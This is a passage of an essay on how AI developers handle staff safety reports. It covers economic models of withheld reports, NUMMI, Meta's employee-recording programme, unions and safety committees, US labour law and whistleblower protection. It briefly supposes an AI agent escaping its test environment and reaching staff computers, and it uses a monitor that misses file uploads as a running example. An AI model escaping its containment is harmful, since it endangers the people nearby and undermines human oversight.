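The moderate council produces the largest total, but the company prefers a weak one and the workers prefer a strong one. If any council costs 5 to run, the weak council leaves the company with 78.75, less than it gets with no council. The company then sets up none, even though a moderate council would still have raised the total to 115. Freeman and Lazear infer that councils will have the right amount of power only if the law requires them. The same reasoning could explain why an AI developer that sincerely wants to hear about hazards might still offer its staff a hotline but no vote.

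Freeman and Lazear find support in American history. In the 1920s many US companies voluntarily set up councils, which at their peak covered about 10% of workers in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities. Some companies wanted only to keep unions out, but many thought councils would improve efficiency. The councils could discuss decisions but couldn't see the company's accounts. Workers complained that they had no real power, and managers complained that workers didn't truly cooperate. When business worsened, many companies took back what little power they had given and cut wages without consulting anyone. Most abandoned their councils within the next decade or so, but the Depression and a new labour law came in the same period, so the model isn't the only possible explanation.

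German works councils, which have legal backing, lasted. *Are the firm owners really worse off with a works council* summarises earlier studies in which councils appeared to make firms more efficient but reduce owners' profits, as the model predicts. Economists still dispute the effect on profits. This research supports the general claim that people share more information when they control how it is used, but none of it measured safety reports, so it leaves open how much this matters for reporting hazards.

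### When a report costs more than it returns

A simple condition applies the economists' argument to safety reports. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms at an AI company. A worker reports a hazard if:

(chance of repair × value of the repair to her) + her share of any gain > (chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation) + bargaining power lost

The value of the repair is what the worker would pay to have the hazard fixed, including for the sake of customers and her own conscience. Lost bargaining power is the harm to her from becoming easier to replace.

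Suppose the tester would pay $20,000 to see the leaky monitor fixed and thinks her report has a 50% chance of getting it fixed. That chance is worth $10,000 to her, and she also expects a $2,000 bonus, so the left side is $12,000. She sees a 2% chance of retaliation that would cost her $250,000, which is an expected loss of $5,000, and she values the bargaining power she would lose at $3,000. The right side is therefore $8,000, which is less than the left, so she reports.

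Now suppose the company announces that it will use staff reports to train an automated tester. She thinks this makes her job less secure, so she raises her estimate of lost bargaining power to $10,000. The right side is now $15,000, and she keeps quiet, even though the hazard is just as serious and the company has punished no one.

The effect on a whole workforce can be large. Suppose 100 testers each find such a hazard, and the values they place on its repair are spread evenly from nothing to $40,000. Before the announcement, the 70 who value it above $12,000 report. Afterwards the threshold is $26,000, and only 35 report. The company could recover the lost reports by guaranteeing the testers' jobs. It could also get better at fixing what they find. If the chance of repair rose to 80%, the left side for the original tester would be $18,000 and she would report again.

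The announcement would silence people even if the company never built the automated tester, because they would act on what they expected to happen. It would most discourage reports of small problems. Someone who thinks a model could kill people will probably report it whatever happens to her job, but someone who has noticed an odd log may decide that reporting it isn't worth the trouble. Aviation's reporting system depends on people taking the trouble to report near misses.

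She could also report the hazard but leave out how she found it. The company would then fix one monitor without learning how to look for the same weakness in its other products. Nobody outside would notice the omission, which makes this kind of silence particularly hard to study. No study has yet measured how often AI staff hold back reports, or parts of them, because they fear what the company will do with their know-how.

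### The dispute over NUMMI

The best-known argument about whether such a system helps workers or uses them concerns a car plant in Fremont, California. General Motors closed the plant in 1982 after years of poor labour relations. In 1984 GM and Toyota reopened it as New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI, with Toyota's methods, the same union and mostly former GM workers.

Work at NUMMI became more standardised. Small teams timed their own jobs with stopwatches, compared ways of doing them, chose the best and wrote it down for everyone to follow. The workers were codifying their own knowledge, a task Taylor had given to managers. Anyone who saw a problem could pull a cord to call for help and, if nobody solved it in time, stop the line.

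Paul Adler, a management professor, thought the workers had gained from this. In *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993), he reported that absenteeism had fallen from at least 20% at the old plant to 3% or 4%, and that in 1991 over 90% of employees said they were satisfied. Workers made thousands of suggestions, and managers adopted most of them. When sales fell in the late 1980s, NUMMI gave workers training and improvement projects instead of laying them off. Adler concluded that people will accept strict procedures, and improve them, if they help to write them and trust the company.

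Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter, two labour activists, called the same approach "management by stress" in *Choosing Sides* (1988). The board above the line showed green where work ran smoothly, yellow where someone had called for help and red where the line had stopped. Parker and Slaughter argued that managers saw an all-green board as a sign of spare capacity. The managers would speed up the line or remove a worker until yellow lights appeared, strengthen the weak points and then tighten the system again. A call for help therefore showed them how close a worker was to her limit.

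Parker and Slaughter made a similar argument about the teams' improvements. A worker who found a quicker way to fit a part used to rest for the seconds it saved. Once the team wrote the method down, the company could fill those seconds with another task. This is the ratchet effect again, except that workers supplied the information themselves.

Adler's figures are inconclusive. Absence may have fallen because people liked the work, or because the plant had strict attendance rules and teammates had to cover for anyone who stayed away. Workers who had lost these jobs once also had reason to be satisfied with having them back. Like hotline counts, suggestion counts show how much workers told the company but little about what they lost by doing so.

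Evidence on injuries bears more directly on safety. In a later study, Adler, Barbara Goldoftas and David Levine examined the plant's introduction of a new model in 1993. California's workplace safety regulator cited NUMMI during that introduction for paying too little attention to ergonomics, the fit between a job and the worker's body. The next model introduction, two years later, went better, so NUMMI was able to learn. But thousands of suggestions from workers had not been enough to keep their jobs safe.

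NUMMI was one plant that combined a union, a promise about jobs and Toyota's engineers, so its case doesn't reveal which of these mattered most. It does show that a company can codify its workers' knowledge and give them something substantial in return. Parker and Slaughter's account of the lights shows how the same company could also use a warning to demand more work.

### Recording the staff of AI companies

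AI developers have a stronger reason than carmakers to collect workers' know-how, because they sell software that does people's work. In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it was installing a tool, the Model Capability Initiative, on their computers. The tool would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites and take occasional screenshots, according to memos seen by Reuters and described in *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Meta wanted to train agents that could use a computer by themselves.

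Meta's models still struggled with simple actions such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Few people could write useful instructions for these, so Meta planned to record employees performing them, much as Tanaka had watched the baker. One memo said that staff could help "simply by doing their daily work". Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees' Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI* (2026) reports that the day before, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had written of a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and people direct and review them. TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents* reports that Meta was also preparing to lay off about 10% of its workforce. The recordings had barely begun, so they can't have caused those layoffs, but employees had reason to worry about later ones.

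The tool collected more than clicks. Jacobs reports in *Meta's AI training effort is capturing employee emails and browsing history*, citing internal documents reviewed by Reuters, that it covered more than 200 apps and websites and captured the contents of emails and messages that US staff received. According to employees' analyses, it also collected browsing history, code changes and clipboard use. One employee thought that a model trained on this data would learn which document to open and what to do next, which is closer to judgement than to mouse control. A Meta spokesperson called the employees' claims "fundamentally inaccurate" but did not address the technical details. Other employees said the post containing that analysis later disappeared.

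Meta staff could not opt out of the programme at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against it. When a cybersecurity engineer asked how Meta would protect the data, Bosworth replied that it was "tightly controlled" (NDTV, *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI But It Didn't*). In early June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later that month, another engineer discovered that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. Meta switched the programme off within hours.

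The cybersecurity engineer's question was close to a safety report, and the concern proved correct. Meta received the warning in time but acted on the danger only after the data had become visible to the whole company. Both supporters and critics of internal channels would recognise this as a failure of follow-up.

By September the programme was still suspended, but Meta had not cancelled it and said it would be optional if it returned. Mathur (2026), in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, notes that Meta has not explained how it used the data. A manager said in July that the company had not trained its latest models on the data, while Bosworth told a staff meeting that month that the data had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true, but employees can't tell from them what happened to their recordings.

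None of these accounts mentions safety reports among the data, and no source shows an AI developer training a model on its staff's safety reports. The tool might have captured a concern that someone typed in one of the apps it covered. The Meta case is good evidence that an AI developer will try to turn its employees' ordinary work into training data without first asking for their consent, but it is much weaker evidence about hotlines. A company that can record everyone's daily work would gain little extra know-how from a few reports a month, so extraction is an unlikely reason for setting up a hotline.

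Other companies have taken up the idea. SpaceX, which now makes the Grok models, told its employees in August that it would train Grok on their data, according to *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*, which cites Business Insider. Employers outside the AI industry are licensing staff emails and chat messages to AI developers. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* reports that the employees may receive no share of the money. One archive for sale belonged to Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. It holds about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, probably including some safety warnings, though the reports on the sale don't mention any. Google, one of the bidders, said it wasn't seeking personal information and that an independent third party would remove or disguise it.

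### What the critics have to answer

Most repairs depend on codifying what a worker knows. If the tester kept her method to herself, she would leave customers' files exposed, whereas the silence of the men in Roy's machine shop deprived their employer of some output.

Those customers benefit from the repair whether or not she gets a bonus, so evidence that a company extracted her knowledge doesn't refute the claim that it reduced risk. Taking the tester's knowledge without a fair return is primarily an injustice to her. It also endangers the public if it makes her and her colleagues less willing to speak up, or if it leaves the launch decision with managers who have reason to play down what she found.

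Highly paid researchers also have unusual bargaining power, because they are hard to replace and can easily find other work. A researcher with several job offers loses little by explaining one clever test. But the fear of extraction may be well founded for contractors whose whole job is to find the kinds of faults that software might learn to find. Wilneida Negrón, who works for the labour group Coworker, told Bussewitz that employers often test more intrusive data collection on the workers with the least power in the labour market. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan likewise observe that people whom the market values less may get worse treatment at work.

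These workers sometimes see hazards that researchers don't. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan describe a case in which people labelling photographs of home interiors found that some showed occupants naked or changing clothes. The labellers raised this on an internal message board because the people in the pictures might not have known that anyone was watching. A developer that relied on its researchers' bargaining power to keep reporting honest could miss warnings like this one. High pay didn't protect Meta's engineers from compulsory recording, though their petition probably made the programme harder to defend.

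Giving workers a say also takes time, which a company in a race may not think it has. Nearly every manager interviewed for the wider project behind Freeman and Lazear's paper complained of delay. The paper compares consultation to a huddle in American football, where players stop to agree on a plan. Suppose a team has time for either one planned play that works 50% of the time or two hurried plays that each work 29% of the time. The two hurried plays give it a 49.6% chance of scoring at least once, so the huddle is just worth it. If the team has time for three hurried plays, the chance rises to 64% and it should skip the huddle. The comparison assumes that a team can try again after a failed play. If a developer's hurried launch causes irreversible harm, later attempts can't make up for it, so the case for consulting first is much stronger than in the model.

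### Signs that separate the two readings

An outsider could check four things to help judge whether a channel mainly reduces risk or mainly extracts knowledge. The first is what the company may do with a report. If it only wants to fix hazards, it loses little by promising in writing to use reports for investigation, repair and safety testing, and to ask the reporter before using them for anything else. Such a promise needs to be audited. Meta said its recordings were "not used for any other purpose" than improving its models, yet it failed to keep them from the rest of the company. An auditor could check who had opened a report and whether it had been used in a training set or a performance review.

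Another sign is whether the repair works. The company could add the tester's six-hour jobs to its test suite, and so acquire her method, while the monitor still missed as many uploads as before. Someone outside the product team should repeat the test that failed. A clean result in 20 new runs would be encouraging, but a monitor that still missed one upload in ten would pass all 20 about 12% of the time, so a company serious about safety would run more.

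Job security shows whether workers lose out by sharing what they know. Auditors could follow people who file reports for two years and compare their pay, promotions and dismissals with those of similar colleagues. They should also look at whole teams, since a company might treat the tester well but replace the contractors who did the same work. A few such cases would prove little, because companies cut jobs for many reasons. A promise of job security like NUMMI's, which the company kept when sales fell, is better evidence because keeping it cost money. Freeman and Lazear would expect the promise to improve reporting too, since people who expect to be there in five years have more reason to care how the company will be doing then.

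The remaining sign is that staff have a say in the decision. At a minimum, the tester would get a reasoned answer and could appeal to someone who hadn't promised the launch date. A stronger arrangement would let staff representatives delay a launch until the company had answered a serious objection. A developer could publish how many launches staff had objected to, how many it had changed as a result, and why it hadn't changed the others. If it never changed any, staff might have been wrong each time, so an outside reviewer would need to read the objections.

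## Whether committees and unions give reports more force

Staff representatives with the power to delay a launch would be new at a frontier developer. Several developers have safety committees, but the powers of these committees differ widely. For someone like the tester, it matters who sits on the committee, what its members may see and whether they can stop anything.

### Four bodies with similar names

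A *management review group* consists of managers and experts who advise the executives. A *board committee* consists of directors. A *joint safety committee* consists of managers and worker representatives, and its remit is safety. Staff often turn to a union with bargaining rights for the same purpose as these committees. The employer has agreed to negotiate with the union or is legally required to.

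| Body | Who chooses the members | What they may see | Power to delay or stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review group | Executives | Usually the full test results, including those for unreleased models | Recommends a delay, and executives decide |
| Board committee | The board | Whatever it asks for, though executives prepare most of it | Can block a release if the board has given it that power |
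| Joint safety committee | Workers or their union choose some members, managers the rest | Accident records, workplaces and documents covered by law or agreement | Usually advises, but in some countries worker representatives can halt dangerous work |
| Union with bargaining rights | Union members elect their officials | Information the union needs for bargaining | Can call a strike within legal limits |

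Joint committees vary most from country to country. In Britain, regulations from 1977 let a recognised union appoint safety representatives, who may inspect the workplace every three months and read relevant documents. If two of them ask for a safety committee, the employer must set one up. Neither the representatives nor the committee can order a halt, but a Swedish safety representative may suspend work if she sees an immediate and serious danger to workers' lives or health and the employer doesn't fix it. The suspension lasts until a government inspector decides, and she owes the employer nothing for the lost time.

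A union's power depends largely on its ability to strike. Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a law firm's guide for British employers, explains that neither side can enforce most collective agreements in court. If an employer breaks a promise to its staff, the union's last resort is industrial action.

### Where the developers' own committees fit

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a management review group. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, the company's leaders appoint the group's members. The group examines test results and safeguards and advises whether a model is safe enough to release. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides and may accept the remaining risk. The group probably knows more about a model's dangers than anyone else in the company, but it can't stop a launch by itself.

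The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee chaired by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, has more formal power. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, and the company's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept that power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but declined to say whether it ever had. Staff don't elect its members, and Compliance helps decide which staff reports it sees. The tester's report would therefore have to pass through several managers before it reached anyone with the power to overrule them.

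Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council is also a management review group. Company executives chair it, and it reviews projects against Google's AI principles. Anthropic gives much of the same work to one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The trust is a check on investors, and the trustees choose their own successors, so staff have no vote there either.

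None of these companies is publicly known to have a joint committee that includes elected staff and whose responsibilities include its models, so researchers cannot compare AI developers that have one with those that don't. They have made that comparison for factories and mines, where they can count injuries.

### What the injury figures show

The best-known British study, *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995), compared injury rates under different safety arrangements at manufacturing plants in a large 1990 workplace survey. At some plants managers dealt with safety alone, while others had worker representatives or a joint committee, and unions chose all, some or none of the workers on it. Plants where unions chose all the worker members had an estimated 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than plants where managers consulted nobody. *The Union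 Effect*, a publication by Britain's trade union federation, the TUC, cites the study as showing that union safety committees halve the injury rate.

That claim is too strong. *Trade unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety* (Nichols, Walters and Tasiran, 2007) repeats the analysis step by step and then applies it to a similar survey from 1998. The specific findings about which arrangement was safest didn't hold up in either set of data. The results supported only the more general conclusion that employers shouldn't leave safety to managers alone. The paper also reports that most studies using these surveys had failed to link unions with fewer injuries, and that research sometimes links unions with more.

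One reason may be *selection*, since people in dangerous jobs have more cause to join a union. Suppose a union organises a foundry with 20 injuries per 1,000 workers and gets the rate down to 15, while a non-union warehouse nearby has a rate of 10. Comparing the two would suggest that unions cause injuries. In *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, Litwin (2000) found from the 1998 survey that unions were more common in accident-prone workplaces and reduced injuries there. In Hazards, a workplace safety magazine, the TUC's head of safety gave the reduction as 24%. But Litwin also found that the benefit didn't rise steadily as the union's position grew stronger. He had only one snapshot of each workplace, so he had to infer how dangerous it would have been without a union.

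The other problem is reporting bias, which may also explain Edmondson's hospital figures. A worker who has a union's support may be more willing to record a sprained wrist.

Alison Morantz, a law professor at Stanford, dealt with this by looking at injuries that are hard to hide. In *Coal Mine Safety: Do Unions Make a Difference?* (2013), she compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Union mines had roughly 15% to 30% fewer traumatic injuries, such as broken bones and amputations. They also had fewer deaths, but her estimates of that reduction ranged from about 30% to about 80% because deaths are rare. Union mines recorded more injuries in total, as one would expect if injuries there are more likely to be reported.

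Morantz's study is the strongest evidence that organised workers can make a workplace safer, because it counts deaths, which a manager can't easily leave out of the records. But it wasn't an experiment, so union mines may have differed in ways that her statistics didn't capture, and earlier studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no such benefit. The results also don't separate the effect of the union from the effect of the powers that came with it, which were much greater than a right to be consulted. The United Mine Workers' standard contract has long let a committee of miners inspect the mine and require the company to pull people out of an area in imminent danger.

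Miners also had a strong reason to use those powers, because a roof collapse could kill them. A union at an AI company would often be protecting strangers, and its members might lose money by doing so, since many staff at frontier developers own shares whose value depends on the next model. The United Auto Workers fought for safer factories but also sided for years with carmakers against stricter fuel-economy rules, which it thought would eliminate members' jobs. An AI union could likewise argue hard about overtime and say little about flaws in how the company monitors its models.

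### What makes a joint committee work

It is hard to tell what a committee does just from the fact that it exists. *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives*, a 2005 report to Britain's workplace safety regulator by Walters, Nichols and colleagues, reviewed earlier research and studied workplaces in chemicals and construction. It found that representatives had most effect where the law backed them, senior managers were committed to safety and to consultation, and representatives were trained and stayed in contact with the people they spoke for. Annalee Yassi and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a 2013 review of research on joint committees, and particularly emphasized a clear, broad mandate backed by law or a union.

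Something closer to a test came in the early 1990s, when Oregon began requiring safety committees in most workplaces. The economist David Weil used inspection records to study whether the committees did for non-union workers what unions did for their members, such as getting inspectors to enforce the rules. In his 1999 study, the gap in enforcement between union and non-union workplaces grew after the change. The committees seem to have helped most where workers already had a union. Weil measured enforcement, not injuries, so his result reflects how well workers could use the law.

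Committee members may also have to choose between speed and representation. *Health, safety and industrial relations* (Leopold and Beaumont, 1983) examined this conflict between efficiency and democracy with committee members from 51 British plants. At an AI developer, three senior researchers could read a safety evaluation in an afternoon, but they might never have met the contractors who found its worst results. A larger elected committee would hear from more people but take longer.

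Secrecy would be the harder problem. A factory representative can show her workmates the unguarded machine, but a representative at a frontier developer might learn about a model that most of the company isn't allowed to discuss, so she couldn't ask the people who elected her what they thought. For the committee to work as Walters and colleagues describe, the company would have to let committee members see unreleased test results, give them time to read the logs, and allow them to consult at least some of the staff who ran the tests.

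### The American rule against company unions

An American developer that wanted to set up such a committee would have to consider section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which forbids an employer to "dominate or interfere with" a labour organisation or support it financially. Congress wrote the rule because many companies had set up employee committees to keep real unions out.

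The definition of a labour organisation includes any committee that employees take part in and that exists at least partly to deal with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work. A committee can qualify without membership fees, elections or a formal name.

The leading case concerns Electromation, a small maker of electrical parts in Indiana that had no union. In late 1988 it changed its attendance bonuses and pay, and 68 employees signed a petition in protest. Managers responded with five "action committees" on subjects such as absenteeism, smoking and pay. The company set each committee's subject and number of employee members, and managers took part. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the Act, ruled that the committees were labour organisations and that Electromation had unlawfully dominated them. A federal appeals court agreed in 1994.

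Safety committees aren't exempt. In 1993 the Board ruled against the chemical company DuPont over several committees, most of them on safety, at a plant in New Jersey. It defined "dealing with" an employer as a pattern in which employees make proposals and managers accept or reject them. That definition excludes meetings where staff only brainstorm or pass on information, and committees that make the decision themselves. In 2001 the Board found no violation at a Crown Cork & Seal can factory in Texas, where teams of employees had authority over matters including production and safety and could stop the line.

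Oddly, these rulings make it legally risky for an AI developer to do what a cautious company might try first, which is to set up a committee of researchers who propose safety changes for managers to accept or reject. A staff committee with the power to halt a launch could be lawful, like the teams at the can factory. A hotline is lawful because each person reports alone, and the Safety Advisory Group is probably lawful because it consists of company leaders and doesn't represent employees.

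Critics of the rule think it deters employers from consulting staff in good faith. Congress passed a bill to relax it in 1996, but President Clinton vetoed it. Defenders answer that a committee can't bargain with managers if it depends on them to exist, and the history of the councils of the 1920s supports this view. The penalty is mild, since the Board mainly orders the employer to disband the committee. Employees may form their own committee, as long as the company doesn't run it or pay for it.

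### Whether a danger to the public is a working condition

All of this applies only if the committee deals with conditions of work or one of the other listed subjects. A factory guard rail plainly qualifies, but a model that might leak a customer's files or help someone attack a hospital may not.

Older cases suggest that the Act doesn't protect reports that are only about harm to outsiders. In 2004 the Board ruled that it didn't protect two nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline because the building was dangerously hot for patients, since they were worried about the patients and not about their own working conditions. In a 2007 case about school bus drivers, the Board protected letters that dealt with the drivers' own terms of employment but not letters that raised only general concerns about children's safety. Employers can also cite a 1964 Supreme Court opinion by Justice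 Potter Stewart, who thought the duty to bargain shouldn't extend to decisions at the core of entrepreneurial control, and the decision to release a product looks very much like one of those.

Staff at an AI developer can argue that safety concerns are also about their own working conditions. An agent that escapes its test environment may reach their computers first. A rushed launch can mean longer hours and less time for each test, both of which are ordinary subjects of bargaining. A researcher ordered to build something she considers dangerous could argue that the content of her work is a working condition. And if a model caused a catastrophe, the people who work on it would be among the victims, though so would everyone else. Neither the Board nor the courts have settled how far these arguments apply to advanced AI.

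Workers would both gain and lose if a model's risk to the public counted as a condition of work. A union could probably demand to bargain over it, but a company could no longer be sure that setting up its own staff advisory committee on the subject was legal. If it didn't count, the company could freely create that committee, but no union could force it to bargain over a launch.

### The union bid at Google DeepMind

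British law raises a similar problem, which affects workers at Google DeepMind's London office. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, which would be a first for a frontier developer. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that 98% backed the bid in a vote of CWU members at DeepMind. Nobody had balloted the roughly 1,000 staff whom the unions would represent, so the vote didn't show how many of the members' colleagues supported the bid.

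A week earlier, Google had agreed to let the US Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. The DeepMind workers wanted Google to end military use of its AI by the United States and Israel, and to restore its promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, DeepMind staff were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to improve products such as Gemini.

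In 2019 Google appointed an outside council to advise it on AI ethics and dissolved it within about ten days, after thousands of employees objected to one of the members. Google had chosen all the members itself. The workers' demand for an independent ethics body would mean little without rules on who appoints its members and whether Google has to follow their advice.

CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that on 19 May DeepMind's leaders refused voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that this gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, which they could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a public tribunal, to order recognition.

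The unions' formal request was much narrower than their campaign. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that they sought to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and that business strategy and corporate governance were understood to be out of scope. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* lists the same three subjects. An employer can agree to bargain over more. Lewis Silkin's list of what a collective agreement may cover includes the allocation of work and duties, which could include a right to refuse a project. But a union recognised by legal order is recognised only for limited purposes.

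Two organisers told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that DeepMind's management now argues staff may negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. If that argument succeeds, the unions could win recognition and still have no right to discuss the ethics body. Recognition would allow them to appoint safety representatives under the 1977 regulations, but those representatives deal with employees' health and safety at work, so a monitor that leaks a customer's files would probably fall outside their remit.

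British law protects strikers only if their dispute is mainly about employment matters such as pay, duties or discipline. So a strike for the right to refuse certain work would have a better chance of protection than a strike against Google's contract with the Pentagon, even if the same people joined both for the same reason.

By 1 December the ballot of all staff had not taken place, according to Steinhorn, whose account is sympathetic to the organisers. The unions would represent about 1,200 people if more voted yes than no. The organisers hope that over half will vote. If 600 did, 301 yes votes, from about a quarter of the office, would be enough to win. Management could then say that most of the staff had never asked for a union, so the turnout may matter nearly as much as the result.

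Google has signed an access agreement with a different union, Prospect. Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, reports that Prospect may now speak to Google employees across the UK about joining. UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, citing the Guardian, adds that the agreement doesn't cover DeepMind and that Google said it had signed to comply with new employment law. Access lets a union hold meetings and recruit, but doesn't give it the right to bargain.

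So far the DeepMind campaign has obtained talks and the prospect of a ballot, but no ethics body, no right of refusal and no change to the military contracts. Steinhorn's sources describe managers as "timid" about opposing the union, and the company is looking to amend a clause that bars researchers for life from disparaging it. A researcher made that clause public after resigning, so her campaign explains this move more directly than the union bid does.

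In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union, a union of Google staff, has more than 1,000 members, but Google has no duty to negotiate with it. Mother Jones' *Google workers tell their employer not to punish schools* (2026) describes a petition the union organised in November 2026 against Google's plan to cut off its search engine for schools that turn off Gemini. Hundreds of workers signed. An engineer in the education department said most staff hadn't known of the decision before Google announced it. Company leaders acknowledged the petition but didn't respond to any of its specific demands. Formal recognition of the union wouldn't have guaranteed a better answer, especially on product strategy, but it would have given the union regular meetings where it could raise the demands again.

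### Letters and coalitions across companies

Some staff campaigns in 2026 were not aimed at any single employer. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Business Today lists signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba.

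The letter made no demands on employers, so chief executives could sign it without delaying a model or giving staff any say. Researchers could state their fears in public with less risk because their bosses had also signed. The letter may also have helped put the idea of pacing on the political agenda, but no government measure can be confidently traced to it.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is closer to an attempt to build collective power. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September, the week Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. The Irish Times reports that she encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Members at several companies could compare how each employer treats safety reports, which nobody inside a single company can do. But the coalition has no right to see documents or to bargain, and no company is known to have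 changed a decision because of it.

A more visible change followed when staff urged executives that month to pause development. Within days, Sam Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, which Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, supported. The timing suggests that staff had some influence but doesn't prove it, because the Hugging Face attack had alarmed executives too, and Altman and Amodei had both warned about AI's dangers for years. Altman's offer also depended on other companies slowing down, and executives feared that an agreement to do so might break antitrust law and that Chinese developers would catch up. Staff at one company can't remove either obstacle, however well they organise.

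### Researchers who are hard to replace

A few individual researchers may have more influence than all these groups combined. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after people. Some can also speak freely about their work and criticise their employers in public. Axios connected their influence to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's decision to drop plans for an additional $25 million in political spending. If that account is right, researchers changed how the company tried to influence politics, but it isn't evidence that they delayed a model.

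Staff have this kind of power because they can threaten to leave, and companies have sometimes given in. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven and several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2026 more than 600 signed a statement opposing the classified Pentagon deal, but Google kept it. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and the cost of AI had weakened their position between the two protests. One DeepMind researcher said staff leverage had never been very direct and had worked by making controversial projects not worth continuing.

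Staff acting together can overrule an AI company's board, but they won't necessarily do so on the side of caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, the only body that could dismiss the chief executive, removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the directors resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Employees had several possible motives, including loyalty, anger at how little the board had explained, and a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk.

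Contractors, who are easier to replace, have much less of this power. A union could narrow the difference if researchers bargained for everyone, but the proposed DeepMind unit covers DeepMind's own staff in London. Steinhorn found broad agreement that those researchers have unusual leverage now, partly because the work changes too fast to train newcomers. The organisers want to win recognition before automation improves enough for the company to claim it no longer needs them.

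## Which reports the law protects

Staff who are easy to replace depend most on the law, but it protects fewer of their reports than they might expect. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation of another law, and many of the hazards that worry AI staff don't involve a violation.

### Dangerous but legal

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a model even though tests show that, after a little coaxing, it will give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If an employee told the government, California's general whistleblower statute wouldn't stop the company from firing her unless the release broke a law or regulation.

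That statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, matters more than most because the majority of frontier developers have their headquarters in California. Its protection is fairly strong where it applies. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for reporting a suspected violation of any federal, state or local law, either to a government agency or inside the company. The tester in the invented case could rely on it if she had good reason to think that the leaky monitor would break a privacy law, but not if she merely thought the launch was reckless.

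No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has passed separate laws for industries such as railways and food, and some federal laws cover reports of dangerous conditions even when nobody has broken a rule. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but only from government employees. Many state courts also let workers sue over a dismissal that violates clear public policy, though workers can rarely predict in advance how a judge will apply that test.

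Contracts can silence people even where a law might have protected them. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A court might have declined to enforce such a promise against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to risk a lawsuit to find out.

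### What SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, closes part of this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and its worker protections have applied since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and has extra duties.

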